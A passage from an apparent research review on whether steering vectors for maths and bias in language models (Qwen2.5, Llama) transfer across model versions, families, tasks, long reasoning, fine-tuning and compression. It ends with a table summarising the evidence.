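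Sinii and colleagues swapped vectors between models that share an origin. They had trained vectors for maths at every layer of the base, instruct and maths versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and of the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They then measured

relative gain = (accuracy with the borrowed vectors − accuracy without vectors) / (accuracy with its own vectors − accuracy without vectors)

A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the model's own, and a negative value means they do harm. Most swaps gave a worthwhile gain. This is encouraging for moving from a base model to its instruct version, but a vector that improves maths may survive training better than one that must cancel a bias exactly. None of these studies applied a vector from one release to a successor trained from scratch.

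Huang and colleagues compared the directions they had found for four kinds of bias in two models from different families, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The average cosine similarity between the two models' directions was 0.010. Both models' activations have 8,192 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.011 in magnitude, so the bias directions were no more similar than chance would produce. Huang and colleagues conclude that users need to build a separate vector for each model.

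That advice is sound, but the comparison doesn't show that the two models represent bias differently, because separately trained models can hold the same information in unrelated directions. The directions in this study also worked barely better than random ones in the models they came from, so they may not have represented the biases well.

The training prompts are easier to reuse on another model than the vector is. When Tan and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen their own vectors, the behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a correlation of 0.77. A user who changes models is therefore better off keeping the labelled complaints and building a new vector from them.

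The table separates evidence on bias from evidence on other behaviours. Results for models above 10 billion parameters are marked "large".

| Condition | Evidence on bias | Evidence on other behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Vector switched off | Bias returns on the next new prompt | The same |
| New questions of the same kind | Works on average in several trials, but some right answers become wrong | About a third of questions moved the wrong way in Braun and colleagues' tests |
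| New wording | Nguyen and Tan's edit for race carried over poorly | Mostly carries over, but weaker and sometimes fragile (Tan and colleagues) |
| New dataset or task | Race vectors worked in 7 of 8 combinations; hiring edit transferred well (large); small gain from BBQ to StereoSet | Trait vectors lost much of their effect in summaries and emails |
| Long reasoning | No stable effect in R1-Distill-Llama-8B (Liu and Sreedhar) | Mixed: vectors failed on two tests in gpt-oss-20b (large), according to Kortukov and colleagues |
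| Many turns | None in these studies | Fell from 36% to 10% with a plain vector and from 93% to 80% with a filtered one (Xenos and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuned model | None in these studies | Old honesty vector still worked (large, Herbster and colleagues); behaviour sometimes returned despite a stored edit (Glass and colleagues) |
| Compressed model | None in these studies; toxicity is the closest | Full-precision vectors still worked with NF4 (Makarov); recomputed vectors were nearly the same (Bhandari and Wade) |
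| Related version from the same weights | No test of an unchanged vector | Maths vectors mostly gave some gain (Sinii and colleagues) |
| New release trained from scratch | None in these studies | None in these studies |
| Another family | Directions unrelated (large, Huang and colleagues); nobody tried the swap itself | Similar behaviours are steerable, but with a new vector for each model (Tan and colleagues) |
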